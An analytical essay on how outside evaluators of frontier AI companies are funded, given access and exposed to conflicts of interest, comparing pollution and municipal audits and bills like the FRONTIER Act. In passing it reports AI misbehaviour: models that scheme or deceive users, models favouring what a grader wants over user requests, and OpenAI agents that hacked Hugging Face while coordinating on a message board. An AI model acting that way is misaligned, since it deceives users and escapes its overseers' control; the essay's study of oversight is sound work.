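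Reputation therefore had some value, but not enough to make the whole market honest. Duflo and colleagues suggest that good auditors survived by using their reputation to protect selected clients from the regulator's attention. Clean plants would pay for that protection, while dirty plants wanted only a cheap report that met the legal requirement, which plenty of other auditors would provide. Reputation should work better where the readers of an audit can refuse to deal with a firm whose auditor they distrust, as investors can. Those readers still need a way to tell good auditors from bad, which Egan-Jones's ratings may have given investors in S&P's case.

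Liability is another possible safeguard, since the risk of losing a licence or a lawsuit gives auditors a reason to be careful. The Gujarat auditors already faced a ban for false reports, but the board distrusted the reports so much that it reviewed most of them only as a formality and rarely had evidence against anyone. Auditors of large companies face a more serious threat because investors who lose money may sue them. None of these studies tests how well that threat works.

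A stronger objection is that a new auditor can waste months learning how a client's systems fit together, while one who has worked with the client for years already knows where to look. Vannutelli found that the Italian reform had larger effects where the assigned auditor had more expertise, so a lottery that sends novices to complicated clients would lose part of the benefit. The Italian government required more experience for larger towns, which was possible because the country had more than 150,000 registered accountants. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier AI models, so a lottery among them would keep picking the same few.

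A common compromise is rotation, where clients choose their auditors but must replace them every few years. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended it for company auditors in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little by itself. The state already barred audit firms from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still routine because auditors who had to leave one plant needed another to hire them.

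Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when the client takes a long time to understand. Italy's three-year terms show that this is practical. The client still has no say over who audits it next.

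## Which pressures on AI evaluators would remain if money were no problem?

Even with ample funding, AI evaluators would need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models. The company can attach conditions, refuse later requests and remove evidence from the published report. METR, for example, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it can't use that money to buy access to a model that a company hasn't released.

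### Access on the company's terms

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which prompted Bak-Coleman's criticism of the forum. They asked AI companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" that same month, according to NPR.

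Anthropic has come closer to this than OpenAI. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the raw reasoning they produce before they answer. It can also review selected alignment tests and records of earlier training runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run.

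OpenAI also limits whom some assessors can talk to. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This might well deter an employee with a safety concern. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

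Some caution about outside access is reasonable, because every outsider with access gives attackers another way in. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key METR used for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. For similar reasons, OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That also gives OpenAI some say over who examines it, much as Italian mayors had before the lottery.

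The hope of future access may matter more than any of these rules. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second assessment. In the worked example, the funding threat raised the detection rate needed from 17% to 29%. If losing access would hurt an evaluator as much as losing funding, the rate needed would stay at 29% even with an endowment.

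A company that ended an evaluator's access after a harsh report would look bad, especially if it had publicly promised that access. But it could answer questions more slowly, approve fewer requests or offer a narrower assessment next time, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary caution. In its letter, the forum calls for protection against retaliation, such as lawsuits and lost funding, but doesn't specifically mention lost access.

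### Evidence the public can't see

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. For the November assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still freely share its broadest conclusions.

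Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Readers can't work out which figure is more likely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to speed up.

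Still, METR's access revealed something the public wouldn't otherwise have known. In its public August report, Anthropic said its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used figures from the private version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, as Brinsa recounts. Anthropic let METR publish this mildly embarrassing comparison, so it evidently didn't redact everything unflattering.

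METR carried out that assessment between August and October. The table compares its terms with those of the two OpenAI pilots that have the most published detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Extensive internal data and interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data and records; approved employees |
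| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose about gaps | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Requests that OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected conclusions | How redactions limit its conclusions |

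All three evaluators can at least warn readers that something important is missing. The signatories of the forum's letter wanted to go further and allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, which is a much narrower category than "any non-public information".

Transluce's terms are more restrictive in another way. If it finds that an internal-only model deceives people, it can tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but it can't publish the result. Companies can use such models in their own research for months before the public hears of them, so this rule covers some of the cases outsiders most need to know about.

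Apollo's rule against redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable will be hard to enforce. Nearly everything an evaluator sees inside an AI company is confidential, so the company will usually have another reason to offer. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This should prevent Apollo from publishing office gossip as fact, but it also lets OpenAI hold back an accurate account that exists only in employees' memories. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

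An outsider who has seen the hidden text can judge whether the company had a good reason to hide it. METR (2026) did this in March for five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR thought publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better. It also pointed out that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. This check is useful, but the public has to trust METR's judgement about the redactions as well as the risk.

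### Computing the evaluator can't buy

A company that gives an evaluator free computing can also limit how much testing the evaluator does. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1% of runs of a certain task. An evaluator with enough computing for 100 runs has a 63% chance of seeing this at least once, but with enough for only 10 runs, the chance is about 10%. The company could therefore make an unfavourable finding much less likely by providing less computing, without disputing any of the evaluator's conclusions.

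A rich evaluator can pay for more runs of a public model, but only the company can provide access to a model it keeps internal. Evaluators could partly address this dependence by publishing how much computing they requested and received, so that readers can judge how thoroughly they tested the model.

### Job offers and old colleagues

An endowment pays an evaluator's bills, but an AI company can still offer one of the evaluator's researchers several times their salary, plus shares. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there at the time.

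The hope of a job doesn't always make an evaluator lenient. An evaluator might try to impress a future employer by finding a problem its own staff had missed, and a study comparing state and federal bank examiners found no support for the idea that examiners were trying to win jobs at banks. But an examiner who offends one bank can apply to hundreds of others. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so an evaluator who offends one of them loses access to a large share of the best-paid jobs in the field.

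OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols for embedded assessors. A cool-off period is usually a fixed wait before someone can move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. It makes a job offer less tempting during an assessment, but it may also deter good researchers from becoming evaluators, because they would temporarily give up some of their best job options.

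People also move from companies and charities to evaluators. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, so two of OpenAI's four assessors have ties to him.

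None of this shows that anyone softened a report, but it could make a second opinion less useful. If two evaluators each miss a certain fault 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they learned from the same people to look in the same places, both could miss it close to 20% of the time.

Earlier work for a company can create a more specific problem. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It will now assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert their alignment. Apollo might find it awkward to report that methods it helped test had failed. But their joint research has produced a result unfavourable to OpenAI, showing that models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what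 users ask for.

Working in the company's offices may strengthen these ties, as Kwak's account of cultural capture would predict. Apollo's evaluators will spend months alongside people who do similar work and share many of their worries about AI. Daily contact with a safety team may make it easier for an evaluator to believe that the team has things under control, but it is also a good way to learn about problems the team hasn't solved.

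### AEF-1 and its gaps

People involved with the AI Evaluator Forum replied to Bak-Coleman's first post in November by pointing to AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent outside evaluations. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Under the standard, the company whose system is being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose relevant potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor holds in it. METR has used AEF-1 for a report on frontier AI risks, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI.

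In a second post, published on December 3, Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has large loopholes. He opens with an invented evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares and left. The evaluator then starts an organisation that evaluates the company, with money from a charity run by their father, who has invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

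The clearest example is the employment question, which covers whether anyone on the evaluation team "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. The METR team could truthfully answer no, even though one member was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR did reveal the talks, but no question on the checklist specifically covered them.

Bak-Coleman also mentions a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to its system card for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but METR's checklist for that report doesn't mention the researcher's recent job there. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

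AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. American heart-disease specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

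Two further objections concern existing pressures. AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as leverage, and it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The second would be easier to fix, though a sensible disclosure rule would need to exempt small stakes, because almost anyone with a pension owns a little of the AI industry.

Bak-Coleman's examples show that the checklist is too narrow, but they don't establish the post's other claim, that the evaluations are "clearly captured". That would require evidence that findings shifted towards the companies' interests. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator would read as covering a job offer. But a less conscientious evaluator could answer every specific question truthfully and still mislead readers.

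Bak-Coleman notes that METR's own policy sets a better test, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the full details of a conflict. Most people would probably want to know about a job offer. The test's main weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess how an outsider would react.

### How many experts would be left?

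The best defence of evaluators with ties to AI companies is that few people can do the work. Testing a frontier model requires knowing how companies train such models and how tests can go wrong, and people learn much of this by working at an AI company. If evaluators in December 2026 had to exclude everyone who had worked for an AI company in the previous four years, a period that began just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they would lose a large share of the people with relevant experience.

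This is a good argument against a ban, but not against disclosure. The *PNAS* rule doesn't stop anyone from publishing, and listing past employers takes a researcher a few minutes. Evaluators could also adopt the heart specialists' rule, so that someone who recently left OpenAI could explain how its systems work while colleagues without that tie wrote the conclusions. This might be difficult in a team of six, especially if half the team came from the same company.

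### When evaluators publish bad news

Defenders can also point to METR's record. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

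METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR published an updated, gentler review alongside the original. METR recommended that readers use the original, which judged the report as Anthropic had first written it. This suggests that METR was not eager to please Anthropic.

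METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, reached similarly mixed conclusions about Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have punished METR for the May review, since it gave METR employee-like access five months later. This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator can criticise an AI company and keep working with it.

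These reviews are evidence of independence only to the extent that a more lenient evaluator would have been less likely to publish them. Suppose that before reading the May review, a reader thought METR was equally likely to be independent or lenient. If an independent evaluator would publish such a review 60% of the time and a lenient one 20% of the time, the review should raise the reader's confidence in METR's independence from 50% to 75%. If a lenient evaluator would publish it 50% of the time, that confidence should rise only to about 55%. These percentages are invented, but the second case is plausible. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing that the risk was low, and a lenient evaluator might do the same to build a reputation for rigour with little harm to its host.

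Nobody can see the criticisms that evaluators withheld, and no second evaluator with the same access has repeated METR's work, the way the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. The stakes have also been fairly low so far. A better test would be an evaluator concluding that a finished model was too dangerous to release, when a delay would cost the company a lot of money. Its behaviour in May might not be a good guide to what it would do then.

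### Captured by a movement?

Some White House officials and other critics accuse a movement, rather than the companies, of capturing AI evaluators. They usually mean effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritize preventing human extinction. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims", argues that many of the forum's members started with money from this movement.

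The accusation fits the definition of capture, since a movement can be a narrow group just as an industry can. But an evaluator captured by people who expect a catastrophe would exaggerate the dangers of AI, whereas one captured by companies would play them down.

METR's May review is evidence against the second kind of bias. After finding Anthropic's argument inadequate, METR went on to explain why the risk was very low anyway. An evaluator determined to raise the alarm could have stopped after the first finding.

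Support for embedded evaluators extends well beyond effective altruism. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter include Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for warning that AI could soon escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such forecasts. People with very different views therefore want evaluators inside AI companies, though the evaluators' own views may be less varied.

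The movement may have more influence over which questions evaluators ask than over how they answer them. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models in training and internal use. These are important subjects, but an evaluator more worried about discrimination or job losses might have started elsewhere. Like the tobacco companies' research council, a funder can influence a whole field by choosing which subjects to fund, even if every study is honest.

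Both accusations could be true of the same evaluator. Someone who fears AI may think better of Anthropic than of its rivals because Anthropic talks about the same fears. They might exaggerate the danger from AI in general while being too generous to one company. To detect this favoritism, an evaluator could assess several companies' models without knowing which company made each one, at least in tests that don't require working inside the company.

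A secure income would not correct sincere but mistaken beliefs, and could even entrench them, because an endowed evaluator never has to persuade a sceptical funder. The forum's letter calls on companies to bring in several evaluators with differing viewpoints and let them say publicly where they disagree. Evaluators could also publish more forecasts, such as how much AI will speed up a company's research by a certain date. If an evaluator's forecasts kept turning out too alarming or too reassuring, readers could correct for that without having to work out what its staff believe.

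## How could an AI evaluator be funded so that its findings cannot cost it its income?

A good funding arrangement can ensure that an evaluator loses no income for reporting honestly, though no arrangement can correct its sincere mistakes. To protect that income, the arrangement must prevent anyone with a stake in the findings from choosing the evaluator or cutting its funding.

| Who provides the money | Who can cut it | Who picks the evaluator | What disciplines a lazy or biased one | How it would probably fail |
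|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, directly | The company, by not renewing the contract | The company | Its reputation, if readers can judge its work | Lenient evaluators win the contracts |
| Donors | Each donor, at the next renewal | Donors decide which evaluators exist, and the company decides which to admit | Donors' questions | Evaluators try to please donors, or the money dries up for unrelated reasons |
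| Government, by yearly vote | The legislature and ministers | The government | Legislators and public auditors | A new government changes the budget or the task |
| A compulsory levy on AI companies | The legislature, or whoever sets the amount | A lottery or an independent body | Back-checks and loss of licence | Politicians or the industry take over the body that runs it |
| An endowment | Nobody, though investments can fall | Trustees choose the work, but the company decides whether to admit them | Very little, unless its charter requires outside review | It grows complacent, or its costs outgrow its capital |
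| Insurers that cover the company's losses | The insurer, or the company by changing insurers | The insurer | The insurer's own losses | Insurers neglect disasters too big for them to pay for |

A company can pay for an evaluation without choosing who does it. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), he has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". This is practical, since Italian towns already pay auditors chosen by lottery. But someone other than the company has to set the fee, or the company could still reward a friendly evaluator with a generous one. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though, like METR, it accepts free use of several companies' models.

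Donations can grow quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. Nine months later, it had $71 million in commitments. But donors can also stop giving quickly, and few evaluators are as well known as METR.

Governments run larger evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put the British AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at over 100. They estimated that METR employed 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had far less money than the British institute. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill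 became law, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the centre alone. But authorising funding only permits Congress to provide it later, so the centre would probably still have to ask for its budget every year.

Brundage and colleagues also discuss levies, insurers and fees from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They think even a small levy could pay for far more auditing, but they don't recommend any payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Their caution is somewhat reassuring, since several of the 48 authors work for evaluators that would gain from almost any of these schemes.

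### Insurers who would bear the loss

The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that trusted a lenient evaluator would then risk its own capital.

Suppose an insurer promises to pay up to $2 billion if a developer's model causes serious harm. If the chance of a full claim is 2% a year, the insurer should expect to pay $40 million a year. If an evaluator wrongly puts the chance at 1%, the insurer will charge enough to cover only $20 million of that and can expect to lose the other $20 million. The insurer so has a strong reason to pay for an accurate evaluation and little to gain from a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditing on similar grounds.

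Inspection and insurance have worked together before. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Boiler explosions are local, and an insurer that covers many boilers soon learns what makes them dangerous. Koivula and Tlaie concede that AI risks are harder to insure because they could be global.

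The insurer in the example would lose $2 billion whether the harm came to $2 billion or $200 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. It could also take years to discover that it had misjudged the risk. If the true chance of a claim is 1% a year, an insurer has about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. Its managers could charge too little, win many clients and retire before a claim exposed the mistake.

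Insurance also depends on liability law, because an insurer cares only about harm for which its client can be held liable. A law that shields developers from lawsuits in return for a safety certificate would therefore weaken the insurer's reason to check them. Some insurers may not want to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

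Even a careful insurer has little reason to publish what its evaluator finds, and a developer that dislikes an insurer's demands can look for another insurer, as Countrywide did with its bank regulator. Insurers therefore seem better suited to funding a second opinion than the main public evaluation. A second opinion could still be valuable, since Standard & Poor's ratings improved when an agency with different funders began rating the same companies.

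### Who hires the auditor under current laws and bills

Most of the American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet the safety outcomes it has set. AI Frontiers traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who has proposed "regulatory markets" in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules go out of date. IVOs would compete, so they would have a reason to keep improving their methods.

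The objection in AI Frontiers is that developers would typically select and pay their own IVO. IVOs would then compete to offer what developers want, which could be rigour but could easily be leniency.

| Law or proposal | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, which commissions the audit | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
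| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed IVOs if it is very large | The developer | Before House committees |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | Failed |
| AI Assessment Fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | The fund | AI companies, through the fund, with possible help from donors | Proposal |
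| Compulsory insurance (AI Frontiers) | Probably the insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Proposal |

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The developers will hire their own auditors, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system.

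In Connecticut, a certificate from an approved IVO will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. California's SB 813 would have gone further by letting companies earn protection from certain lawsuits. The more a certificate is worth, the more reason companies have to look for an IVO that grants it easily. Companies could have up to five IVOs to choose from, and one lenient IVO could be enough to lower the standard for everyone.

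Voluntary promises don't settle who chooses the evaluator either. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to working with outside auditors or evaluators, but a company can keep that promise by using an evaluator it chooses and pays.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply to developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI and took in more than $50 million over three years. Each developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the audit's result.

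That rule prevents the crudest conflicts of interest, such as the Ohio mayor's being paid $12 for each conviction. It doesn't stop a developer from paying a friendly auditor in full, or from replacing an auditor that writes a harsh report. An auditor could also get nearly all its income from one developer, because the rule allows ordinary audit fees.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. The section on IVOs has no rule about their fees, and it leaves an Under Secretary of Commerce to write regulations on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure. Those regulations might limit how much an IVO could earn from one client, but they probably couldn't take away a choice that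 the bill gives developers.

Several parts of the bill would make an IVO more independent than today's evaluators. The IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't suppress it. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives the IVO a reason to report problems, but it might also encourage a cautious IVO to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

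The bill's test of adequate safeguards is vague. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model passes, so a lenient IVO could easily defend a generous judgement.

IVOs would also be nearly immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death or serious injury. This could persuade more organisations to become IVOs, which the field needs. But it would also remove most of the threat of lawsuits, which keeps financial auditors careful, so the licensing authority would have to be good at catching bad work.

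Congress could fix the bill's main weakness with fairly small changes. The bill already requires large developers to pay a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could extend that fee to cover evaluations and assign the IVOs by lottery. It could then check how well this worked using the bill's yearly reports on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since July 23, when the House referred it to two committees. Even if the bill clears committee, it could wait a long time for a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17.

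Koivula and Tlaie's fund would separate AI companies from their evaluators by selecting and paying the evaluators itself. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. But AI companies would contribute by agreement, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money. A company that disliked a report could therefore stop contributing. Making the payments compulsory would solve this without changing the rest of the plan.

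### What one evaluator might cost

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an example of the work an evaluator may have to do at short notice. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board where the agents had communicated.

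Suppose an evaluator uses $400,000 worth of AI models every six days to read transcripts and run tests, or about $24 million worth a year. Fifty staff at $400,000 each, including benefits and offices, would add $20 million, for a total of about $44 million a year. These figures are illustrative, and the computing bill is the least certain because an evaluator wouldn't carry out an urgent investigation every week. At half that pace, the total would be about $32 million.

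An endowment that paid out 4.5% a year would need about $980 million to provide $44 million annually. That is about 2.6% of the estimated sum that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away. The evaluator would have to sell any Anthropic shares it received.

Rising costs are a bigger problem for an endowment than for a levy. If evaluators need twice as much computing in a few years, this one will need another $24 million a year. An endowment would need about $540 million in additional capital to produce that income, whereas a levy would only have to collect the extra $24 million each year.

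The levy rate needed to raise $44 million depends on how much the companies earn. Five developers that each just met the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for the largest companies would together earn about $8.3 billion a year, so the rate would be 0.53%. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, the rate would be 0.044%, or 44 cents for every $1,000.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest charging each company 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that the charge would be $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. The charge on one company at the top of that range could fund the whole evaluator in this example.

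A law shouldn't fix the levy's rate, though, because AI companies' revenue is changing quickly. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. A fixed-rate levy that raised $44 million one year would have raised about $207 million the next, and its proceeds could fall just as sharply in a slump. It would be better to set the evaluator's budget first and then divide it among the companies.

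Revenue may also be the wrong basis for dividing the levy among companies. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so basing the levy on total revenue would charge it for much more than its AI work. Spending on AI development, which the FRONTIER Act already defines, would be a fairer measure, although companies would then have a reason to label some of that spending as something else.

### A market fall and a hostile legislature

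An endowment and a levy are vulnerable to different shocks. The table assumes that each provides $44 million to begin with.

| Event | Endowment | Levy at a fixed rate | Levy for a fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices and company revenues both fall by 30% | $31 million | $31 million | $44 million |
| Congress cuts the levy as sharply as it cut the consumer bureau's funding cap in 2025 | $44 million | $24 million | $24 million |
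| Congress repeals the levy | $44 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Congress repeals evaluators' right of access | $44 million, but no guaranteed access | $44 million, but no guaranteed access | $44 million, but no guaranteed access |

The evaluator could soften the effect of the market fall by drawing 4.5% of the endowment's average value over the previous three years. Its income would fall to about $40 million in the first year, $35 million in the second and $31 million in the third, giving it time to cut costs or wait for prices to recover. If it kept spending $44 million a year, it would be drawing 6.4% of the endowment's reduced value, which it probably couldn't sustain.

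A levy that raises a fixed sum is more reliable in a recession, because the companies have to pay the same total even if they earn less. In the example with $100 billion of revenue, the rate would rise from 0.044% to 0.063%, a difference few companies would notice. But if one company went bankrupt, the others would have to cover its share.

An endowment is clearly safer from politicians than a levy. Congress can repeal a levy in a single vote, and large AI companies could lobby for repeal without mentioning any particular report. Congress could tax an endowment's investment income, but a 20% tax would take at most $9 million of the $44 million, and it would be hard to pass without affecting other charities.

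The last row of the table matters because someone could silence an endowed evaluator without controlling its money, by getting the law changed so that AI companies could refuse to admit it.

A levy with a reserve seems the best compromise. A reserve of two years' spending would be $88 million, about an eleventh of what the endowment would need. If Congress repealed the levy, the evaluator could keep working until voters had elected a new House. A nonprofit would have to hold the reserve, because Congress could easily take it from a government account.

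The levy could also build an endowment. If companies paid twice what the evaluator needed and it invested the extra $44 million each year at a 4.5% return, it would have $980 million in about sixteen years. This might appeal to people who expect AI evaluation to matter for decades, but an evaluator that didn't need to ask anyone for money would need permanent outside reviewers.

### A design in order of priority

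The most valuable change would be to stop AI companies from choosing their evaluators. A public lottery could assign one from a list of licensed organisations with the right expertise, and the company could object only by identifying a specific conflict of interest. Assigned auditors reported far more pollution in the Gujarat experiment, and Italian towns' auditors seem to have become less lenient after a lottery replaced the mayor's choice. This evidence is directly about auditors, but it applies to AI only by analogy.

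Assigning evaluators by lottery requires a large enough pool, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI. One answer is to assign a lead evaluator and let it hire specialists in fields such as biology or cyberattacks, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. The lead evaluator would need to choose these specialists itself, because the company being evaluated could regain some control by recommending them.

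Central assignment also gives power to the official who licenses evaluators, since that official can exclude strict organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, this would be an Under Secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, with advice from expert panels. This power would be harder to abuse if the official had to publish reasons for every refusal and rejected organisations could appeal to a court.

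Next, the evaluator could be paid a fixed fee from a compulsory levy. The fee has to cover the cost of careful work, which the average fee under Gujarat's old system didn't. But the experiment there couldn't separate the fee's effect from the effects of the other changes it tested at the same time. The case for a levy rests on an analogy with bank regulators, and even among them, dependence on banks' fees wasn't always associated with leniency.

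Back-checks should follow as soon as a second qualified evaluator is available. In the earlier worked example, rechecking a random fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, would catch too few biased findings to keep the overseer honest if it feared for its funding. With secure funding, only 17% of biased findings would need to be detected. Rechecking a fifth would achieve that if the second evaluator exposed at least five out of six of the biased findings it rechecked. The example's numbers are invented, but they show why secure funding and back-checks work better together.

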